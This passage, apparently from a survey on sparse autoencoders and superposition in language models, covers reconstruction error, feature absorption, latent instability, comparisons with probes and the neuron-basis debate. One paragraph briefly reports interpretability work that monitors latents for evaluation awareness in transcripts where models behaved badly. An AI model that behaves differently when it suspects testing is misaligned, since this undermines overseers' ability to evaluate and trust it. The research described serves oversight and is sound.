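Open dictionaries let researchers outside the large laboratories study the missing part. *Gemma Scope* (2024) provided JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. It also included transcoders, which use sparse latents to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input. Replacing part of the model with transcoders harmed its predictions more than using equally sparse autoencoders on the block's output.

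Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used these dictionaries and a similar set for Llama 3.1 8B to examine the error vector h − ĥ. They looked for the linear map B that best predicts the error from the activation vector h, which splits the error into two parts:

h − ĥ = Bh + nonlinear error

A two-dimensional layer shows how each part can arise. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for the second coordinate. If h is (3, 2), the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 2). The error always equals the second coordinate, so a linear map predicts it exactly. Now suppose the dictionary has that latent, but it activates only above a threshold of 0.5. A value of 2 is reconstructed without error, while a value of 0.3 becomes zero and leaves an error of 0.3, a pattern that no linear map can reproduce.

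Engels and colleagues fitted the map on 150,000 activation vectors and tested it on another 97,000. The map typically explained about half of the error's variance, ranging from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, except in the first and last few layers, where it did worse.

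Shrinkage alone does not explain this, although the reconstructions were still about 10% shorter than the originals. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as h, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries are failing to learn large parts of the activation space. If so, a small additional component without a sparsity requirement might capture some of what is missing.

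Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, but in the middle layers almost all of the improvement was in the linear part of the error. With the number of active latents held at about 60, the nonlinear part remained a roughly constant share of the variance as the dictionaries grew. In the other layers tested, it seemed to shrink somewhat. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, adding latents will never remove the nonlinear part, and the fitted curves suggest that some linear error would also remain. This would help explain the constant term that Gao and colleagues found.

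The makeup of the nonlinear part is less clear. Engels and colleagues took one dictionary whose error was split about equally between the linear and nonlinear parts, and trained a new autoencoder on each part. The autoencoder for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. Latents from the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences support their view that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, but are too small to show that it contains none.

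For each activation vector, Engels and colleagues searched for a better combination of latents from the same dictionary, keeping the number of active latents unchanged. This reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Allowing more latents to be active did reduce the nonlinear part, so some of it may come from the sparsity limit, which forces the autoencoder to leave out weak features.

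When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. They also describe earlier work by Wes Gurnee, who found that reconstruction errors damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found no such difference when they compared the errors with changes that point from one real activation vector towards another. The errors therefore carry information that the model uses, but they are not unusually damaging. A steering experiment that checks for side effects only among a dictionary's latents could miss effects on the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

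### Newer and broader collections

The largest dictionaries with a published size still seem to be from 2024. Since then, researchers have mostly applied the method to more layers and larger models.

Google DeepMind's second collection, from December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for the residual stream, attention output and neuron output of every layer. Most have about 16,000 or 262,000 latents, but the collection also includes residual-stream autoencoders with a million latents at four depths in each model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports a total of more than a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data.

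The collection includes crosscoders, which are meant to recover features that a model spreads over several layers. Each crosscoder latent reads one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. McDougall and colleagues also made versions for the chat models by continuing to train the original autoencoders on conversations. In their tests on Gemma 3 1B, widening the dictionary and allowing more latents to be active at once improved reconstruction but had little effect on automated interpretability scores. Latents that were active less often tended to be slightly more interpretable.

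Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* in May 2026, with TopK autoencoders for every layer of seven models. The largest model has 35 billion parameters, and the autoencoders have between 32,000 and 128,000 latents each. Some of the models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network.

| Model | Where the dictionaries apply | Most latents in one dictionary |
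|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | middle layer | 34 million |
| GPT-4 | one late layer | 16 million |
| Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | every layer | 1 million |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, up to 35 billion parameters | every layer | 128,000 |

Nobody has shown that the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Qwen. If it does, a dictionary of 128,000 latents would mostly lack separate latents for concepts that occur less than about once in 128,000 tokens. These collections would then probably describe many layers, each in less detail than the 2024 dictionaries described a single layer.

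The interpretability company Goodfire has worked on much larger models. Its *under the hood of a reasoning model* announced two open autoencoders for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, one trained on varied reasoning problems and the other on mathematics. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activation vectors in one night by modifying software that normally serves the model to users. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for their one-layer model. The size of the language model is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to collecting activations, but easier collection does not reduce the number of latents needed for rare concepts.

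### What laboratories use them for now

The Qwen team uses latents in developing its models. One model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer to an English question. The team found a highly active latent for Chinese, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text. During fine-tuning, they also added a penalty on latents for the unwanted language. For reinforcement learning, they turned up latents linked to repetition to produce examples of endless repetition, a rare failure, and trained the model to avoid it.

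*Qwen-Scope* also compares benchmarks by the latents that their questions activate. If two benchmarks activate mostly the same latents, they probably test similar abilities, and one may be redundant. Other applications include detecting toxic text in several languages and writing training examples for safety topics that existing data cover poorly. For most of these purposes, a latent can be useful without corresponding exactly to one of the model's own features.

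Anthropic researchers use autoencoders to investigate worrying behaviour. According to *Circuits Updates* (2026), they usually start with transcripts in which a model has behaved badly and look for important latents active in them. These latents may represent, for example, distress or evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The researchers can then monitor other transcripts for the same latents, or build attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another and the output.

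The number of activations makes this difficult. With 300 active latents per token, a 1,000-token transcript produces 300,000 activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice. For the report that accompanied Claude Opus 4.6, the team compared contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant latents, but still finds the work unwieldy.

A group in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the residual stream over each conversational turn and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active latents of an ordinary autoencoder mainly reflected digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the turn-averaged one responded to incorrect answers to number puzzles.

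In a larger comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 74% correct compared with 95% for ordinary latents, which often include specific words from the text. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although it still expects the tools to be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues are more interested in applying autoencoders to practical problems, such as debugging strange behaviour, than in designing new kinds. The questions they leave open include how much the dictionaries miss and how much this matters in practice.

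## Are the latents the model's own features?

Filtering toxic text only requires a latent that is active on toxic text, but explaining how a model reaches an answer requires latents that correspond to features the model uses. Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents, and the dictionary that does this best may divide the activations into different features from the ones the model uses.

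### A thousand latents for two features

When a latent such as the one for base64 splits in a larger dictionary, the model may have the narrower features. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) that the training objective can also cause splitting on its own.

The artificial data had two features. Each vector was one of two opposite points in a 100-dimensional space, both at distance 2 from the origin, plus noise with a variance of 1 in every dimension. The ideal dictionary has two latents, one for each point. Autoencoders with only two latents learned roughly this solution when the sparsity penalty was suitable.

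Makelov and colleagues then built a dictionary of 1,000 latents with directions drawn at random from the same kind of data. It had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary at every penalty they compared, up to the point where the ideal latents were active on fewer than 2% of vectors. They estimated both losses for unlimited data, so more training data would not help. The autoencoders they trained with many latents also ended up using many of them.

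Noise probably explains the result. The two points contribute 4 to the average squared length of a vector and the noise contributes 100, so two latents leave almost everything unreconstructed. Additional latents can capture some of the noise. Activations in a language model are presumably less noisy, but the constant term in Gao and colleagues' scaling law may come from a noise-like component, which could also cause some of the splitting in real dictionaries.

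A feature can also have no latent. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In one part of the model, the activations represent both the recipient (Mary) and the repeated name (John). Their autoencoders found a latent for almost every recipient, but never for more than 22 of the 216 names in the repeated role, across a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties. The vectors for recipients were only somewhat longer than those for repeated names. Shrinking the recipient's part of the activations produced more latents for repeated names.

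### Why a general latent falls silent

In feature absorption, a latent seems to represent a general concept but does not activate on some inputs where the concept is present, because a more specific latent represents it there instead. *A Is for Absorption* shows how the sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length 1. Whenever the "short" feature is active, the S feature is active too.

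Now consider a dictionary of two latents, where δ is a number between 0 and 1:

- Latent 1 reads along w₁ − δw₂ and adds w₁ to the reconstruction.
- Latent 2 reads along w₂ and adds w₂ + δw₁.

With δ = 0, each latent matches one feature. The latents have these values:

| Word | Activation vector | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | w₁ | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| "short" | w₁ + w₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | w₁ + w₂ |
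| "dog" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so δ affects the loss only through the sparsity penalty. On "short", the latent values add up to 2 − δ, which is smallest at δ = 1. At δ = 1, latent 1 does not activate on "short", although the word starts with S, and latent 2 supplies both directions.

This derivation lets the second decoder column grow longer than 1, which autoencoders normally don't allow. Rescaling the column to length 1 raises latent 2's value on "short" to √(1 + δ²). The sum then falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, so the penalty still favours absorption. A TopK autoencoder limits the number of active latents rather than their values, and full absorption lowers that number from two to one. *C²R* (2026) proves for a two-latent case that both kinds of sparsity favour absorption over the correct latents when reconstruction is equally good.

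The derivation covers only one family of solutions, so it doesn't prove what training will produce. To check, *A Is for Absorption* trained autoencoders with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the general feature's latent stayed inactive whenever the specific feature was present. The latents for the other two features were still correct.

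Absorption was only partial when the general feature varied in strength or the specific feature occasionally occurred without it. The general latent then still activated alongside the specific one, but more weakly than it should have.

Four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions are not in superposition, so absorption is a fault of the dictionary that can occur whether or not the model's own features overlap. Absorption also mixes feature directions within a latent, so steering with the "short" latent would push the model towards "starts with S" too, even without any interference inside the model.

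### Absorption in Gemma 2 2B

The example of "short" comes from a real dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. One latent seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, is 0.81 out of 1. But the latent doesn't activate on "short", although a linear probe finds the first letter there and the model can name it. A latent that responds to variants of "short" activates instead.

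The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, the "short" latent is about five times as active on this word as the main latent is on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Removing it greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. Removing only the part of the latent outside the S direction had no significant effect, so the model was using the absorbed part.

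*A Is for Absorption* found absorption in every dictionary it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rate at about 35% of the words that the probe classified correctly. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. The measurement counts only cases where the main latent is inactive and a single other latent dominates, so it probably misses many. But it depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and it covers only first letters. Nobody knows whether a latent for deception, say, would have as many gaps.

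Some splits leave no gaps. In another Gemma dictionary, one latent responds to words that start with a capital L and another to words that start with a lowercase l, so a researcher who finds both has covered the whole concept. Absorption is harder to notice because the examples that activate a latent most strongly can all fit its description.

### Narrow dictionaries and Matryoshka dictionaries

A smaller dictionary has less absorption but tends to merge features that occur together, which is called hedging. In a variation on the example, "starts with S" occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with "short" on 5%, and the dictionary has room for only one latent. If the latent adds just w₁, it misses w₂ on 5% of inputs, for an expected squared error of 0.05. If it adds w₁ + 0.2w₂, the error falls to 0.04. Minimising reconstruction error alone therefore leads to a mixture. Shi and colleagues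 point out that a mixture isn't always a mistake, because the model may have merged the features itself, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues sometimes did.

Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to keep general latents intact as dictionaries grow. Training requires a small group of latents to reconstruct the activations by itself, then a larger group that contains the small one, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose the smallest group includes the latent for S but not the one for "short". The group's squared error on "short" is then 2 if the S latent is inactive and 1 if it is active, so training penalizes absorption.

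*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes absorption, splitting and latents for combinations such as "red triangle" to the pressure towards sparsity. The best comparison of its remedy, the Matryoshka dictionary, with other designs comes from SAEBench, a set of eight tests that Karvonen and colleagues applied to more than 200 dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka dictionaries with about 65,000 latents led on five of the eight tests, though not on reconstruction. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption for every other design.

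A later audit recommended against using two of the eight tests because their scores were unreliable, but it did not examine the absorption test. Matryoshka training also imposes a general-to-specific hierarchy on the latents. This may make them more dependable, but it doesn't show that the model organises its own features that way.

### Do the same latents appear again?

If latents were the model's own features, dictionaries of different sizes should contain the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether there is a single correct list of latents, which would have to be complete and contain only latents that cannot be broken down further.

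One test of completeness was to move latents from a dictionary of 1,536 latents into one of 768, both trained on GPT-2 small. A latent unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had missed some information. There were 657 such latents, including one for the phrase "make sure". A latent that closely resembled an existing one usually made the reconstruction worse, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

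To see whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This autoencoder represented each direction as a sum of about four of 2,304 more basic directions. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini could pick out the right latent from a description of its parts 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Leask and colleagues attribute such combinations to the pressure towards sparsity, which can also produce latents like the one for "the" in physics texts.

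The results for Einstein are less conclusive. The basic directions explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the test doesn't examine how the model uses them. The directions of features can overlap because the things they represent occur in the same texts, as happened with related words in the networks of Prieto and colleagues. A model might well have a feature for Einstein that overlaps in this way with those for scientists and Germany, and that feature would also break down into parts.

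Training the same dictionary twice is a simpler test. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. They used the same data in the same order, so the runs differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as recurring if another run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. The design of the autoencoder made a large difference:

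| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The designs that reconstruct best here are also the least repeatable. More training improved repeatability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Leask and colleagues had earlier found that 94% of latents recurred in a second run, using a much smaller dictionary of 3,072 latents trained with a sparsity penalty.

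Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents and found that the unstable ones, which rarely recur, contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, even when they removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency. Unstable latents more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

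However, the directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a part of the activation space that was largely the same in every run, so the latents were not just noise. To explain this, Gerasimov and colleagues constructed data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The plane was fairly repeatable, but each run divided it up differently.

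GPT-2 may have crowded regions like this one, but the resemblance is loose, because the unstable directions effectively used about 60% of the available dimensions and the plane used two out of 32. Where this explanation applies, the description of a single latent will depend on the random seed, but the group of latents still corresponds to something in the model.

### Testing against random networks and random dictionaries

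A dictionary can score well without learning the model's features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of the latents were stable, but automated interpretability scores could still be high. Even a random network passes on information about its input, so a latent can respond consistently to certain words without reflecting anything the network has learned.

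Stricter tests separate trained from random networks. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers that predict chess moves, where the true state of the board is known. Reconstructing the board from the trained model's dictionaries gave a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a random model. Simple linear probes scored 0.98, so the dictionaries captured information about the board, but not all of it.

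Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and randomised part of the dictionary instead. Their dictionaries had 73,728 latents. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the autoencoder trained normally. In another, the encoder directions stayed fixed. In the mildest version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

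| Test | Fully trained | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For example, the editing test involves changing latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. Judging by these scores alone, the random dictionaries were about as good as the trained ones.

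The mildest version is less random than it sounds, though, because it leaves plenty of room for learning. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach about 0.6 with the feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

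Results were clearly worse on some tests when the directions were completely fixed. Fixing either the encoder or the decoder lowered the variance explained from 85% to about 60%, and editing scores fell to around 0.6. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Makelov and colleagues also tried fixed random decoders in their study of GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues report that these were markedly worse than trained ones at controlling which name the model chose. So the directions that training finds matter, but several popular tests barely detect the difference.

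### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Artificial data allow a more direct check because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the right sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if any latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK found three). An ordinary TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

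This test is hard because sparse optimisation needs a width of order k log(n/k), about 100 here, and the layer is barely wide enough. But TopK's success on equally common features shows that the layer held the information, and the variance explained did not indicate that the other designs had missed it. The designs may rank differently on language models, because these artificial features were independent and pointed in random directions.

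### Features that curve

Some features may need several dimensions, such as the circle for the days of the week that Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. According to Shi and colleagues, replacing only the values in the circle's two dimensions with those from another prompt had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. This suggests that the circle carries the information those models use for questions about days.

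A dictionary can represent the same circle with different numbers of latents. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point exactly, but most points need two active latents. With twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart, each point needs only one active latent, but the reconstruction misses about 2% of the squared length on average. With 24 latents, the error falls to about 0.6%. Each further latent reduces the error slightly, so a larger dictionary can always split the circle more finely, although the model has only one circle.

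These extra latents may take the place of rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the total loss is

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of latents devoted to it, and Lᵢ is its remaining loss with that many latents. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or surface.) Suppose a curved feature is active on 10% of inputs, and one more latent would lower its loss by 0.01. The total loss then falls by 0.001. Now take a feature that is active on one input in 10,000 and has no latent yet. Even if its first latent lowers its loss by 1, the total falls by only 0.0001. With a limited number of latents, training would therefore refine the common curve and ignore the rare feature. The formula assumes that each latent responds to just one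 feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces.

Bhalla and colleagues (2026) looked for curved features in Llama 3.1 8B with five designs of autoencoder, as Shi and colleagues describe. The autoencoders used many more latents for a curve than the number of dimensions it occupies. Each latent covered a stretch of the curve. Among the latents for years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit. Latents within the colour, day and temperature groups did not have especially similar directions, but statistics on which latents were active together could identify the groups. Someone interpreting these latents one at a time would miss the curve.

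It's still unclear whether such shapes are single features. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the months formed a circle even though the data contained twelve separate words. A dictionary with one latent per month would match the inputs, but describing the circle would better capture how the network arranges them.

### Are simple probes better?

A linear probe is the obvious alternative to a latent for detecting a known concept. Training a probe uses labelled examples to find the best direction for the concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. No sparse autoencoder in *A Is for Absorption* detected first letters as well as a probe.

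Latents have not consistently improved classifiers, even when labels are scarce or unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on latents with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Shi and colleagues report that logistic regression on the ordinary activations did better on average in all four settings, although latents did better on some datasets. Adding latents to a combination of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. In a separate comparison on 500 concepts in two Gemma models, five supervised methods detected the concepts better than latents did. Google DeepMind's 2025 work on practical tasks, which Korznikov and colleagues cite, also had negative results.

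These comparisons are good evidence against using an individual latent as a detector when you have labelled examples of the concept. They are weaker evidence about whether latents match the model's features, because a probe can find information that the model never uses, and its direction may combine several of the model's features.

Researchers who still favour dictionaries mostly defend them as a way to discover concepts. You can't train a probe for a behaviour you haven't thought of, but you may notice it by examining latents. Shi and colleagues note that the comparisons with probes did not measure this benefit. Leask and colleagues think sparse autoencoders can be useful even if there is no single correct list of latents, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of the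 method itself. A practical compromise is to use a dictionary to find a suspicious pattern, collect examples of it, and then train a probe to detect it reliably.

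## How far do trained language models rely on superposition?

A trained language model doesn't come with a list of its features, so researchers have to infer superposition from measurements. They would have good evidence of superposition in a layer if they found that a decoder can recover more features from the layer than it has dimensions, that the directions of these features overlap, and that the rest of the model uses them. Shi and colleagues call the number of recoverable features per dimension the packing degree. If a decoder can recover 3,000 features from a layer of 1,000 dimensions, the packing degree is 3.

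Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition because they also appear when perpendicular feature directions don't line up with the neurons, or when two features happen to end up on the same neuron during training even though others are free. Most of the debate has still been about neurons because they are easy to count and examine. In a transformer, these neurons are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks.

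### Word pairs in the early layers

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for more than 100 features in the neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words and people's occupations. The researchers used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons of a layer. If a probe with k = 1 detects a feature well, one neuron is enough to identify it.

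The errors of a one-neuron probe also help show what the neuron represents. Suppose a neuron fires on every French noun, but half of its activations are on other tokens. Either the neuron is polysemantic, or it represents a broader feature, such as French text in general. A neuron that fires only on the probe's target but misses many cases may represent a narrower feature.

Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in the early layers responded to large collections of unrelated word sequences. To identify a pair such as "social security", the model combined several of these neurons. Ten neurons taken three at a time give 120 combinations, so a few neurons can represent many sequences. Toy networks with superposition tend to have large weights and negative biases, and the first quarter of the MLP layers showed more of this pattern than the rest.

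In the middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. Gurnee and colleagues did not think they could prove that any neuron was monosemantic, and a probe can only test features that someone has thought of. On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons. As models grew, some features gained their own neuron, others split into finer features, and many did not change.

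These results are good evidence that features shared neurons in the early layers of these models, but they don't include a count of features. Even the smallest model has about 2,000 neurons per layer, roughly 20 times the number of features tested. The conclusion that features outnumber neurons therefore depends on the huge number of word combinations in a language and on the resemblance to toy models.

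### The case for reading neurons directly

In their 2026 study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for one grammatical task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They selected a small set of neurons, called a circuit, replaced the activations of all the others with their averages, and measured the difference between the scores of the two verbs. The circuit's faithfulness is

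(circuit alone − everything averaged) / (full model − everything averaged)

If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.95. In the reverse test, averaging just the circuit should remove the model's preference. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, so the circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder latents.

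Earlier comparisons were less favourable to neurons partly because they used the output of the MLP block, where the neurons' activations have already been converted into the coordinates of the residual stream. Circuits made of the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these outputs. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap.

A small circuit shows that only a few neurons matter for a task, but those neurons may also matter for other tasks. If five neurons jointly represented "plural subject" and each also helped represent four unrelated features, the circuit for verb agreement would still be small.

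*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, whose only example of superposition was the car signal spread over dog neurons. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and nobody seems to have published a second circuit of this kind.

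Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% of the new network's. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that each responded to unrelated things.

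For language models, Cammarata's main estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. It concerns poles rather than whole neurons, because most current language models have gated neurons, which can take large positive and negative values. A gated neuron reads the activation vector h along two directions, g and u, and its activation is

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor, the gate, is close to zero unless g · h is positive. The second factor can have either sign. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions.

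Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures seem to arise as a neuron's meaning broadens during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

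These figures are a large change from 2023, when GPT-4's explanations worked well for only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons. Cammarata, who started that project at OpenAI, credits better tools and newer models. But the neuron in a one-layer model that responded to citations, Korean text and other inputs doesn't seem to represent a single concept, even a coarse or gradually extended one.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped its activations into modes according to these connections. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Given only a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from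 random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since most random text has little to do with any given neuron. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from the description was a harder test, and recovered 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They still found some polysemantic neurons.

### What counts as one meaning?

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes software and scripture if judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

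They interpreted neurons' output vectors with the J-lens. As Elie describes in *J-space, open models*, this method changes the residual stream slightly at one layer, records how the final layer responds, averages over many texts, and converts the result into scores for possible next tokens. For a neuron's output vector, these scores show which tokens the neuron tends to promote.

The J-lens measures a neuron's effects on tokens, which gives a more direct test of superposition than a list of activating texts. If a neuron served two unrelated features, its fixed output vector would have to contribute to both, so whenever one feature activated the neuron, it would also push the model towards the other. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, the J-lens could miss a second concept that mainly affects the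 model's internal processing.

Cammarata's 90% is compatible with some superposition, because it counts the positive and negative poles of a neuron separately. If each pole represents one thing and the two things are unrelated, the neuron holds two features pointing in opposite directions, like an antipodal pair in the toy models. Even if every pole had a single meaning, a layer could represent twice as many features as it has neurons.

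The estimate also depends on how much weak activations count. One neuron activates strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. In the samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, but this figure covers only strong activations. Interference would be easiest to find among weak activations, because small overlaps cause small false signals.

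To test how much weak activations matter, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% in the selected experts to zero for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But as with the reconstructions of GPT-4's activations, a small drop in performance can be equivalent to training with much less compute.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied a similar test to 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, asking how many neurons each could keep on a token without raising its loss by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number required per token grew from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also grew with size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families.

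Mixtures of experts complicate the comparison. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it intact. If its neurons are counted too, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixtures of experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the component that chooses which experts process a token. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. It's unclear whether this also applies to the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

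None of this shows whether the neurons mix unrelated features. A model may need more neurons per token because it represents more about each token, and sparse activity doesn't rule out mixing, because toy networks start sharing neurons as sparsity increases. More relevant evidence would come from checking whether people can describe what each neuron does, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's estimate.

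### More facts than neurons

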